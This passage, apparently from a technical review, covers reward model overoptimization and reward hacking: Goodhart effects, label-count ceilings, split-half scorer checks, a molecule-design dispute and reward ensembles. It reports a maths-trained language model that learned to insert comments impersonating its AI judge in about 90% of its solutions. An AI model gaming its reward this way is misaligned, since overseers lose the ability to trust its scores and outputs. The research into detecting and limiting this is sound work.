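RM-Bench also contains, in effect, conflict pairs. In its hard comparisons the worse answer has the more elaborate style, while in its easy ones the better answer does. PRISM ranked 90.6% of the easy comparisons correctly but only 46.9% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. No other model in the comparison exceeded 53% on the hard ones. A reward can evidently have almost no overall correlation with length or tone and still favor style over substance when the two conflict. Oddly, the qualities GPT-4o rates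 for PRISM include helpfulness, and penalizing a correlation with helpfulness would work against most evaluators' goals.

PRISM needs a list of cues in advance, which *DynaCF* (2026), an edit-based method, is designed to avoid. CausalRM, developed by Yang and colleagues, doesn't need a list. It splits a language model's embedding into causal and non-causal parts and gives the scoring head only the causal part. A second head is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal part, while the embedding is adjusted to make that head fail. A third component reconstructs the original embedding from both parts, so that neither can become empty, and a further penalty limits how much information the causal part carries.

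CausalRM predicted human preferences about chatbot answers with 72.3% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for a standard reward model. On conversations from other sources, its accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 59.7%. The difference was larger after optimization. Language models trained on maths problems with CausalRM's reward got 74.0% of the final answers right, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the standard model's reward. On problems from other collections, the figures were 89.6% and 83.1%. These are averages over three runs.

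In the most direct test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one 94% of the time, almost the same proportion as in the 300-pair example. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of answers of both kinds. The standard model's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 59.2%, while CausalRM's fell by only 1.7 points. If the additions were independent, 42% of the test pairs had the phrase in only one answer. A model that ranked those pairs by the phrase alone and the rest as well as before would score about 62%, slightly better than the standard model did.

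It isn't obvious why CausalRM was so little affected by the phrase. The phrase predicted the labels, and the method removes predictive information from the non-causal part, which should push the phrase into the part that determines the reward. The limit on information may have helped by discarding a cue that was mostly redundant, although the same limit could discard the target if the cue were easier to encode. The training set also contained thousands of conflict pairs, in which the phrase favoured the rejected answer. A set of 300 comparisons with the same proportions would contain about 12.

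## What the generator does with a flawed reward

A learned reward can agree with the target on almost every labelled output and still lead a generator to produce outputs that score badly on the target. During optimization, the target score typically improves for a while, then gets worse while the learned reward keeps rising. *Overoptimization* is optimization past that turning point, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when people start aiming for it.

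### An error that hardly shows in the labels

Suppose a generator's images differ in two features, $x$ and $c$, which are independent and have standard normal distributions. Let $x$ be how well an image shows mountains from inside a train, and let $c$ be how green it is compared with the average. The learned reward and the target are

$$r = x + 0.2\,c, \qquad T = x - 0.05\,c^2.$$

Making an image slightly greener or greyer than average barely affects how well it meets the target, but making it extremely green or grey ruins it. Greenness is a spurious cue because images with $c = 1$ and $c = -1$ meet the target equally well, yet their scores differ by 0.4.

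Across the generator's initial outputs, the learned reward $r$ has variance 1.04, the target $T$ has variance 1.005 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is $1/\sqrt{1.04 \times 1.005} \approx 0.98$. They put about 93% of random pairs in the same order. Among the 600 images in 300 labelled pairs, only one or two would have a $c$ above 3 or below −3, and even at 3 the penalty is just 0.45.

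Suppose training can raise $x$ by 2 and $c$ by 10, because there is a limit to how clearly a picture can show the window, but it can always be made greener. The learned reward of an average image rises from 0 to 4, with half of the increase coming from greenness, while the target falls from 0 to $2 - 5 = -3$. The spinning robot arm in Tien and colleagues' experiments was a similar case.

A KL penalty would help considerably in this example. Shifting the mean of a standard normal feature by $\delta$ adds $\delta^2/2$ nats to the KL divergence, so moving $x$ by 2 adds 2 nats and moving $c$ by 10 adds 50. An optimizer that maximizes learned reward at a fixed KL divergence would move $c$ only a fifth as far as $x$. Best-of-N selection would never find an image with $c = 10$, since it can only choose among images the generator already produces.

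Selection can still go wrong if the errors lie among the highest scores. Suppose a learned reward is reliable except for the 5% of outputs that it scores highest. If any of 50 sampled outputs falls in that 5%, the selected output does too, which happens $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$ of the time. But only one random pair in 400 has both outputs in that 5%, so 300 comparisons would contain fewer than one such pair on average. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, constructed a reward of this kind for 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. Among the top-scoring summaries, they made the score fall as the true quality rose. As $N$ increased, the quality of the selected summary first rose and then declined.

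*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of these methods, concludes that a reward has to be reliable on the outputs that optimization will favor. A random sample may contain very few of these outputs.

### Wasted and harmful optimization

If the target were simply $T = x$, greenness would waste some optimization, but further optimization would never lower the target. With normally distributed features, a generator that uses $K$ nats as efficiently as possible moves $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations along the learned direction. The target then rises by $\sqrt{2K}$ times the cosine between the learned and true directions. In the earlier example with 300 labels and 1,024 features, the cosine was 0.26, so two nats would raise the target by about 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 2 under a perfect reward.

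Gao and colleagues analyse a similar case in which the learned reward equals the target $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed, each additional point of learned reward brings on average

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

points of target. This fraction is always positive, so the target keeps rising with the learned reward. In their experiments the target eventually fell, so noise of this kind could not be the whole explanation.

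Gao and colleagues classify the possibilities using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart effects. The noise case is *regressional*. In a *causal* case, a feature correlates with quality only through a common cause, as many confounded cues do. They expected this to look much like the noise case in their data. In an *extremal* case, a relationship that holds in the training data breaks down far from that data, as when longer answers are better up to a point and worse beyond it. They thought extremal effects were mainly responsible for the fall.

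Whether a cue is wasteful or harmful therefore depends on how the target behaves when the cue goes far outside its usual range. Chance cues and confounded cues can both be either wasteful or harmful, and the same cue can change from one to the other. In the greenness example, with $x$ already at 2, moving $c$ to 2 lowers the target by only 0.2, but moving it to about 6.3 cancels the entire gain from $x$. Labels on ordinary images can't distinguish this target from $T = x$ very well, because the two are nearly equal on those images.

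### How far to trust a correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the loss of correlation to define *reward hacking*, in which the learned reward correlates with the target on outputs from a starting generator, but optimizing it makes the generator do worse on the target than it did at the start. This definition is stricter than that of overoptimization, which requires only a fall from the peak. Laidlaw and colleagues found reward hacking in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in a language model trained with a learned reward.

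They also prove that the target must improve if the optimized generator stays close enough to the starting one. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a simple version of this result. Rescale $r$ and $T$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting outputs, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. Then $T = \rho\, r + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e$, where $e$ has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with $r$. Optimization can't change the average of $e$ by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so

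$$\text{gain in } T \;\geq\; \rho \times (\text{gain in } r) - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far the generator has moved. For best-of-N selection it equals $N^2/(2N-1) - 1$, or roughly $N/2$, whereas the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $N$. With the correlation of 0.98 from the example, the inequality guarantees a gain of about one standard deviation for the best of 8. It no longer guarantees any gain at about the best of 400, where the KL divergence from the starting generator is only 5 nats.

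That is the worst case for any pair of rewards with this correlation. In the greenness example, the best of 400 would raise the target by 2.9 standard deviations, because the normal distribution produces so few extremely green images. We can't tell from the correlation alone which of these outcomes to expect. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead of KL, which often gave better results on the target in their experiments.

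### Early measurements of overoptimization

Before 2022, researchers had often seen generators overoptimize a learned reward but had rarely measured it carefully, because human labels were too expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by simulating the evaluator, as described earlier, and using its score as the target. In the main experiments, each reward model learned from 90,000 simulated comparisons, and the generator was a 1.2-billion-parameter language model.

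With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, two simple formulas described how the target changed:

$$T_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad T_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. $\alpha$ measures how quickly the target improves at the start, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the errors accumulate. For best-of-N, the curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to $N = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

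Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, so the target peaked higher and fell more slowly. More labels also helped, although neither constant changed consistently with the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, optimization improved the target very little.

The averages conceal a lot of variation between individual questions. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small reward model's favourite among 10 answers was "A sponge". Its favourite among 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the learned reward from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the evaluator's score from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, it preferred an answer about potholes, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. (In molecule design, researchers dispute whether gaps like this between two scores come from optimization at all.)

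Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to produce the same improvement or the same damage, so a KL limit that suits one method may be wrong for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted the target against the learned reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect as stopping early, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A larger generator, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization, but its target peaked at almost the same divergence.

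Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization and two related methods to train language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on tens of thousands of human comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 judged the results. Quality again rose and then fell as the permitted KL divergence increased. With the loosest limits, quality often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. For models of a given size, the accuracy of the implicit reward on comparisons was almost unrelated to the quality of the generator's summaries.

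Rafailov and colleagues also tested how much of the implicit reward a summary's length could explain. Length explained more of it in smaller models and under tighter KL limits. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or room to change relies on simpler features. A tight limit may therefore keep a generator from taking an easy cue to an extreme while making that cue a larger part of what it learns. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent overoptimization.

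### A ceiling set by the number of labels

Gao and colleagues did not find a formula for how the target depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. In this model, each response in a large pool has a target value drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random subset of the pool available as answers, and each response is included with the same probability $p$. An evaluator has compared $M$ pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of their values.

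A high $p$ means that responses judged for one prompt are often candidates for another. Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a stylized measure of how well preference data carries over between prompts. The most favourable case is $p = 1$, where every judged response is a possible answer to every prompt.

If the optimized generator stays within $K$ nats of the starting one, its average gain over the starting generator is at most

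$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The proof has two parts, one for the KL budget and one for the labels.

1. For any function $f$, its average under the optimized generator is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the starting generator. Let $f = t(R - \mu)$, where $R$ is the target value of the chosen response and $t > 0$. The starting generator chooses without regard to the target, so the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. The gain is therefore at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
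2. The $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of these are available for a new prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain can't exceed the expected advantage of the best judged response that is available. The best of $m$ normal draws lies on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean, and a similar calculation with a random number of candidates gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

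The second part uses the same property of the normal distribution as the earlier estimate of the largest chance correlation.

Aouad and colleagues prove a lower bound as well. If $p\sqrt{2M} \geq 4$, there is a way to choose the pairs, the starting generator and the learned reward so that the gain is at least

$$c\,\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K,\; \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Their method takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair among them. With 300 comparisons this gives a complete ranking of 24 responses, because $24 \times 23/2 = 276$. For large $M$ and $K$, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$. The same formula holds for labels with Bradley-Terry noise, except that $c$ then depends on the amount of noise.

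The table shows the results at $p = 1$. The last column is the expected gain from picking the best of the fully ranked responses when the labels contain no errors.

| Comparisons | Ceiling on the gain | KL budget that reaches the ceiling | Best-of-N with that KL | Gain from a full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.6σ | 6.4 nats | 1,600 | 1.9σ |
| 3,000 | 4.2σ | 8.7 nats | 16,000 | 2.4σ |
| 30,000 | 4.7σ | 11.0 nats | 160,000 | 2.8σ |

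Collecting a hundred times as many labels raises the ceiling by less than a third. A small $p$ has a larger effect, since it multiplies $M$ directly. At $p = 0.01$, 300 comparisons support a gain of at most 2.0σ, and it takes 30,000 to get back to 3.6σ.

Choosing comparisons one at a time can do better than ranking every pair. In a knockout tournament, 300 error-free comparisons find the best of 301 responses, for an expected gain of 2.9σ. The theorem doesn't apply here because later pairs depend on earlier results, and Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive comparisons to future work.

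They recommend a KL budget close to $\log(pM)$ because a smaller one forgoes improvement and a larger one risks overoptimization. The theorem directly supports only the first half of this advice, since it limits the gain but doesn't imply that the target will fall. In the proof of the lower bound, the learned reward of each response is its expected target value given the labels, so the average learned reward always equals the average target and overoptimization can't happen. Real reward models depart from this ideal in ways the theorem doesn't describe.

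### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues simulated the evaluator with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They applied best-of-$N$ selection to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest target value that each reward model reached at any $N$. They also reweighted the responses to approximate KL-regularized reinforcement learning.

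A curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97–99% of the variance in these peaks without label noise. It still explained 95–96% when the labels were drawn from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed about a third of them. For the smallest reward model without noise, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$.

The results clearly show diminishing returns from more labels, but they don't confirm the exact formula. For the smallest model, a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well as one in $\sqrt{\log M}$ without noise (99.0%) and slightly better with it. This is unsurprising, because the two are nearly linear functions of each other between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The fits also left $a$ and $b$ free, so they test the shape of the curve but not the ceilings in the table. The researchers found each peak by looking at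 the target, which someone with only 300 human labels could not do.

The target values weren't normally distributed either. In the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, low values were more extreme than high ones. They take this as a sign that the fit doesn't depend on assuming a normal distribution. They did not test human labels or train a generator.

### Responses that have features in common

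The main objection to the theory is that it treats the values of different responses as independent, which means a label gives no information about responses the evaluator hasn't seen. Real reward models generalize through shared features. If a person likes five pictures with a window frame, those labels are some evidence about every other picture with one.

Shared features can raise the gain above the ceiling. In the earlier example with 300 labels and 30 features, the learned direction had a cosine of 0.85 with the true one. If the target is linear in those features, a KL budget of 10 nats raises it by $0.85 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 3.8$ standard deviations, which exceeds the ceiling of 3.6. A larger budget would raise it further as long as the relationship stayed linear. The 300 labels are enough here because they are used to estimate only 30 weights, whereas in Aouad and colleagues' model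 they are used to identify good responses one by one.

The same generalization lets a spurious cue spread. A reward model that learns a weight on greenness applies it to every picture the generator could produce, including pictures far greener than any in the labelled set. If responses had nothing in common, a chance preference for a few green pictures would affect only those pictures. The model that treats responses as independent therefore leaves out both why a few hundred labels can work and how they usually fail.

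The experiments depend on shared features, because the test prompts were new and the evaluator had compared none of the responses to them. Read literally, the theory predicts no gain when no candidate has been judged. The gains that Aouad and colleagues measured must therefore have come from generalization, which the theory accounts for only through the number $p$. The curve fits anyway, but the fit is better evidence for an empirical regularity than for the explanation behind it. The ceiling of 6.4 nats for 300 comparisons is at most a rough guide, and anyone using it as a budget would also have to guess $p$.

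### Fewer labels and noisier labels

Khalaf and colleagues trained small reward models, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 pairs of answers. A larger reward model, itself trained on human preferences, labeled the pairs and served as the target. In half of the runs, the researchers added 25% random label noise. They used four random seeds per condition and applied best-of-N to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each.

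The rise and fall of the target was easier to see with fewer labels and more pronounced with noise. It also occurred without noise, so label errors aren't necessary for it. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a reward model with little data makes errors that vary more sharply between answers, so that a small $N$ can produce a misleading early improvement.

In some runs, the target instead fell as soon as selection began, so the best choice was to ignore the reward. Khalaf and colleagues say this may happen especially with large training sets, because the errors can show up early. So a visible peak at a small $N$ doesn't mean that a reward model is worse than one without a peak. In some noisy runs with 20,000 and 80,000 pairs, the target fell or stayed flat at first and improved only at large $N$. The researchers call this "reward grokking" and don't explain it.

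The averaging estimator from the discussion of overfitting gives a rough idea of how 25% label noise would affect a smaller set. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random halves the average signal and leaves the random error about the same, so 300 noisy labels are about as informative as 75 clean ones. With 30 features, the cosine between the learned and true directions would fall from 0.85 to 0.62. More of the optimization would then go into chance cues, which could waste effort or do harm, depending on the cues.

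Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that the target has at most one peak or trough as $N$ increases. If this were true, it would make the best $N$ easy to find, but the theorem is too general as stated. Let $u$ be the percentile of an output's learned reward, and suppose that the target is $u - 2u^{10} + u^{100}$, plus a constant to keep it positive. Leaving out the constant, the average target under best-of-N selection is

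$$\frac{N}{N+1} - \frac{2N}{N+10} + \frac{N}{N+100}.$$

This value rises from 0.33 at $N = 1$ to 0.35 at $N = 2$, falls to −0.36 at about $N = 60$, and climbs back towards 0. The example is artificial, and a single peak may still be usual, but a search that stops at the first turning point could miss a better one.

### Fewer labels or fewer prompts

A small feedback project can be short of prompts as well as labels. Fewer labels make the reward less accurate, while fewer prompts give the generator less variety to train on, even with the same reward. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the number of comparisons increased with the number of prompts, at 300 per prompt. Their smallest training set had 600 comparisons but only two prompts, so part of the improvement with $M$ may have come from training on more prompts.

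Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a language model to solve maths problems, using a fixed, weaker model's verdict on each solution as the reward. Correct answers provided an independent measure of the target. In one experiment they used only 20% of the training problems and kept everything else the same.

With the smaller set, the learned reward rose faster on the training problems. On new problems, it rose more slowly after an initial period, and the generator got fewer answers right. Kenton and colleagues call this faster reward hacking, a description that fits the training problems better than the new ones.

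Kenton and colleagues also compared this with training on a reward for correct answers. Using the smaller set hurt that generator's performance on new problems much more. Learning to convince the judge apparently generalized more easily than learning mathematics. They think this is because a judge makes similar errors on all sorts of questions, while mathematical skills tend to be specific to certain problems. If so, a few prompts can be enough for a generator to learn a cue that works everywhere.

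With the full set of problems, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, among other tricks. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions after 30% of the training. In 2022, Gao and colleagues expected their models to be too weak to manipulate a reward actively, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. It's hard to tell whether the impersonation was deliberate manipulation or just a habit that training rewarded, but checking the judge on ordinary solutions would not have revealed it in either case.

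HERO's main tasks were short of both labels and prompts, with 512 labels on a single prompt. Using one prompt concentrates the labels on the outputs that matter for it, which in Aouad and colleagues' terms means a high $p$. But a cue shared by all pictures for that prompt stays confounded with the target.

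## Comparing scorers trained on separate labels

Anyone who fits a reward to a few hundred labels can check it against a second reward fitted to different labels for the same target. If both rewards give high scores to the same outputs, those scores are unlikely to be an accident of one set of labels.

The full version of this test uses three scorers. Researchers split the labels into two halves and train the reward on the first. They train one control scorer on the same half with a different random seed (the *seed control*) and another on the second half (the *label control*). Then they compare the three scores on the outputs the reward rates highest. A gap between the reward and the seed control means part of the score depends on the training seed, which is a sign of underspecification. If the reward differs more from the label control than from the seed control, it has probably learned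 chance cues from its half of the labels.

The comparison needs no labels beyond those used for training. A researcher can generate 10,000 images, take the 100 with the highest rewards and look up their control scores in seconds.

### The dispute over molecule design

*On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to drug design. The labels, taken from the public database ChEMBL, were laboratory measurements of whether a molecule acts on a particular protein. There were 842 molecules for EGFR (40 active), 667 for JAK2 (140 active) and 842 for DRD2 (59 active).

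Each scorer was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each classified a molecule as active or inactive. The score was the share of trees that classified the molecule as active. The trees used 1,024 yes-or-no features that record which small chemical fragments a molecule contains. Each half of the EGFR data had only about 20 active molecules, so many fragments could have matched activity by chance.

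Renz and colleagues optimized the score with three generators: a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines molecules, a neural network that writes molecules as strings of characters, and a search through a learned embedding. They ran each generator ten times per protein. The optimized score kept rising while both control scores lagged behind, and the label control's score sometimes fell. According to *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper, the gap to the label control was larger than the gap to the other control, a sign that biases in the data mattered more than those of a single model. The optimized molecules also resembled those in the first half of the data more than those in the second.

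Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting biases of the scorer. They recommended stopping the optimization when the control scores stop rising.

### The scorers disagreed from the start

This conclusion assumes that ordinary molecules with high rewards also have high control scores. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) questioned that assumption, which nobody had checked, in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. If it is false, a lagging control score is not evidence against the generator.

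Langevin and colleagues set aside 10% of each dataset before splitting the rest into halves. This left few held-out molecules, so the researchers added about ten times as many close chemical variants. The variants didn't need labels because the aim was only to compare scores. Before any generator had optimized the reward, the reward and the label control already differed among the molecules with the highest rewards, by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On EGFR, the highest rewards were between 0.5 and 0.6, and the label control gave those molecules less than 0.2.

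They then asked whether this disagreement was large enough to account for the gap during optimization. For this they built *tolerance intervals*, which are ranges that should contain a stated share of a population:

1. They divided the range of the reward into 25 bins and recorded the control scores of the held-out molecules in each bin.
2. At a given step of the optimization, they took the reward of each molecule the generator was producing and drew ten control scores at random from the matching bin.
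3. They found the interval that contained 95% of the scores drawn. This is what to expect if generated molecules behave like held-out molecules with the same reward.

The control scores never fell below these intervals. For EGFR and DRD2, the top-scoring held-out molecules already resembled the first half of the data more than the second, so optimization may not have caused that pattern either.

This explanation is regressional in the Goodhart taxonomy, because optimizing a generator for high scores also favors molecules that score high by chance. Renz and colleagues' explanation also requires generated molecules to have lower control scores than ordinary molecules with the same reward. Langevin and colleagues found no evidence of this.

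Langevin and colleagues' test could easily have missed a problem beyond initial disagreement between the scorers, however. By their description, the intervals cover the scores of individual molecules, but the curves compared with them are averages over each run. Suppose individual control scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the interval extends about 0.2 below its centre. An average over 100 independent molecules has a standard error of only 0.01, so it could fall 0.15 below the centre, which would be overwhelming evidence of an additional problem, and still lie inside the interval. The held-out molecules also can't provide a comparison for rewards higher than any of their own. Langevin and colleagues write in one place that they cannot rule out initial disagreement as the full explanation, and elsewhere that it does explain the gap. The evidence supports the first, weaker claim.

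### Making the scorers agree

Langevin and colleagues next looked for cases in which the scorers agreed from the start. For JAK2, they increased the number of trees in each random forest from 100 to 200. They also required each leaf, or final branch of a tree, to contain at least three training molecules instead of one. Larger leaves prevent a single odd molecule from determining a prediction, and more trees average out the effect of the seed.

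For another protein, ALDH1, they changed the split. From 173 measured molecules they formed 18 pairs of similar active molecules and 46 pairs of similar inactive ones, then put one molecule from each pair in each half, so each scorer learned from only 64 labels. The remaining 45 molecules were the test set.

In both cases the scorers largely agreed on held-out molecules, and the control scores rose with the reward when the three generators optimized it. This is good evidence that much of the original gap came from the scorers. But the generators now also started from the held-out molecules instead of a random sample of ChEMBL, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better scorers from that of a better starting point.

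The matched split can also lead both scorers to learn the same chance cue. If each molecule in one half has a near-copy in the other, a fragment that happens to accompany activity in the first half will probably do so in the second. The JAK2 result doesn't depend on matching, but larger leaves can make scores less extreme, which would shrink the gap even if the scorers ranked molecules no more consistently.

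Two points hold regardless of the dispute. Disagreement between scorers can be measured before any optimization, and a large disagreement is a good reason not to start. But agreement did not make the molecules useful. On both proteins, the neural network produced molecules with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur-sulphur bonds, which Langevin and colleagues describe as highly unlike drugs. Each scorer had learned to predict activity on one protein, and its labels did not penalize molecules that chemists could not use.

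Liu and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, still list reward exploitation and biased predictors among the field's recurring failures. They also report that a widely used score for how well a molecule fits a protein rises with the molecule's size, so a generator can raise it by adding atoms. Adding atoms would also raise the score from a control scorer with the same bias.

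### What agreement measures

The averaging estimator from the discussion of overfitting shows how to interpret a gap. Train two such scorers on separate sets of $n$ labels, with signal strength $s$ and $d$ independent features as before. Their errors are independent, so the correlation between their scores on new outputs is about

$$\rho = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + d/n},$$

which is the square of each scorer's cosine with the true direction. A researcher can therefore estimate how well a reward matches the target by taking the square root of its correlation with the label control.

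With 150 labels in each half, 30 features and $s = 0.5$, the correlation is 0.56 and the cosine is 0.75. Suppose the generator produces 10,000 images and the researcher keeps the 100 with the highest rewards. On average, their reward is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, their control score 1.5 and their target score 2.0. The control score falls further below the reward than the target score does because the control scorer has its own errors. This supports Langevin and colleagues' point that a lagging control score does not by itself show how badly the optimized outputs miss the target.

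A confounded cue can make two scorers agree even when both are inaccurate. Suppose greenness is irrelevant to the target but predicts the labels as strongly as all the relevant features together. Both scorers learn to use greenness because it predicts the labels in both halves of the data.

| Features and cues | Correlation between the two scorers | Cosine with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 features, no confounded cue | 0.04 | 0.19 |
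| 30 features, no confounded cue | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 30 features plus a strong confounded cue | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Adding the confounded cue makes both scorers worse but increases their agreement. The same happens with evaluator bias when one person supplies all the labels. A researcher who chose between two embeddings by how well their scorers agree could therefore pick the one that represents the cue more strongly.

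Human preference data show a gap like the one in the molecule experiments. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate parts of a dataset of tens of thousands of human comparisons. They then optimized a language model against one reward model and measured the results with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved away from its starting point. The two reward models came from language models trained on the same text, so the gap may understate the problem.

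### Shuffled labels

Two scorers can also agree by chance. In the example with 30 features, two scorers trained on coin-toss labels have an average correlation of zero, but the standard deviation across pairs is $1/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.18$, so a single pair could easily reach 0.3. Comparing the scorers on more images doesn't reduce this variation, because it comes from the labels.

A permutation test measures this baseline. The researcher shuffles the labels among the outputs, trains both scorers again and records their correlation, then repeats this a few hundred times. With a scoring head on a fixed embedding, each repetition is quick. In the example, the real correlation of 0.56 would be about three standard deviations above the shuffled average. With 1,024 equally strong features, the expected correlation of 0.035 would be hard to distinguish from chance, because the shuffled values would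 have a standard deviation of 0.031.

Shuffling can also reveal a faulty split. Suppose 300 images come from ten noise seeds and each seed has images in both halves. If the researcher shuffles labels between seeds, so that all images from one seed share a label, both scorers can learn the same association between a seed's appearance and its random label. High agreement after shuffling would show that the halves were not independent. The same check would suit Langevin and colleagues' matched pairs, with both molecules in a pair receiving the same random label, but their paper doesn't report such a check.

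Shuffling the labels cannot show whether agreement between scorers comes from the target or from a confounded cue such as greenness. It removes the labels' connection to both, so agreement falls to the baseline either way.

### Giving up half the labels

Training a control scorer uses labels that could have improved the reward. In the 30-feature example, training on 150 labels instead of 300 lowers the cosine with the target from 0.85 to 0.75, which reduces the gain from a given amount of optimization by about 12%. With 1,024 features, the reduction is about 28%. Langevin and colleagues raise this objection to Renz and colleagues' stopping rule, and add that holding out so much data may not be feasible when data is scarce.

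One answer is to use the halves only for diagnosis and then train the final reward on everything. The correlation between the halves can still be used to predict how well the final reward will do. Doubling the labels halves $d/n$, so the squared cosine of the final reward with the target becomes

$$\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910 to estimate the reliability of a whole test from the correlation between its halves. A correlation of 0.56 gives a reliability of 0.71, whose square root is 0.85, as expected. The weakness of this approach is that it leaves no independent scorer for monitoring the final reward while the generator optimizes it.

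In *cross-fitting*, the researcher optimizes against the first scorer and checks the results with the second, then swaps the two scorers and repeats the process. This uses every label for both optimization and checking and produces two estimates of the gap, but it requires a second optimization run. Each scorer is still trained on only 150 labels.

Five-fold cross-validation would let each scorer train on more labels (240), but any two scorers would share 180 of them and therefore many chance cues. In the averaging model, two such scorers trained on coin-toss labels would correlate at 0.75. With real labels and 30 features they would correlate at 0.92, which would lead the researcher to estimate a cosine of 0.96 with the target when the true figure is 0.82. To keep the control independent, the researcher would have to train it on the remaining 60 labels alone, which would make it a poor scorer.

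For 300 labels, the best compromise is probably to repeat the half-and-half comparison over several random splits, keeping each noise seed in only one half, and then to train the final reward on all the labels. A single split is imprecise. In the 30-feature example, its correlation would vary by about 0.11 around the expected value of 0.56. Repeating the split reduces the variation from how the labels are divided, but not the variation from which 300 labels the evaluator supplied.

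### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model *ensemble* applies the same idea during optimization. Several scorers rate every output, and the generator receives a combined score that is lower when their ratings differ.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test of this approach for language models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model simulated the evaluator and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels. They trained five small reward models on the data and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

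With best-of-12,500 selection, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final target score by about 30% over a single model with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance prevented overoptimization in both cases, but averaging the scores did not prevent it with noisy labels. Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, and its performance suffered noticeably.

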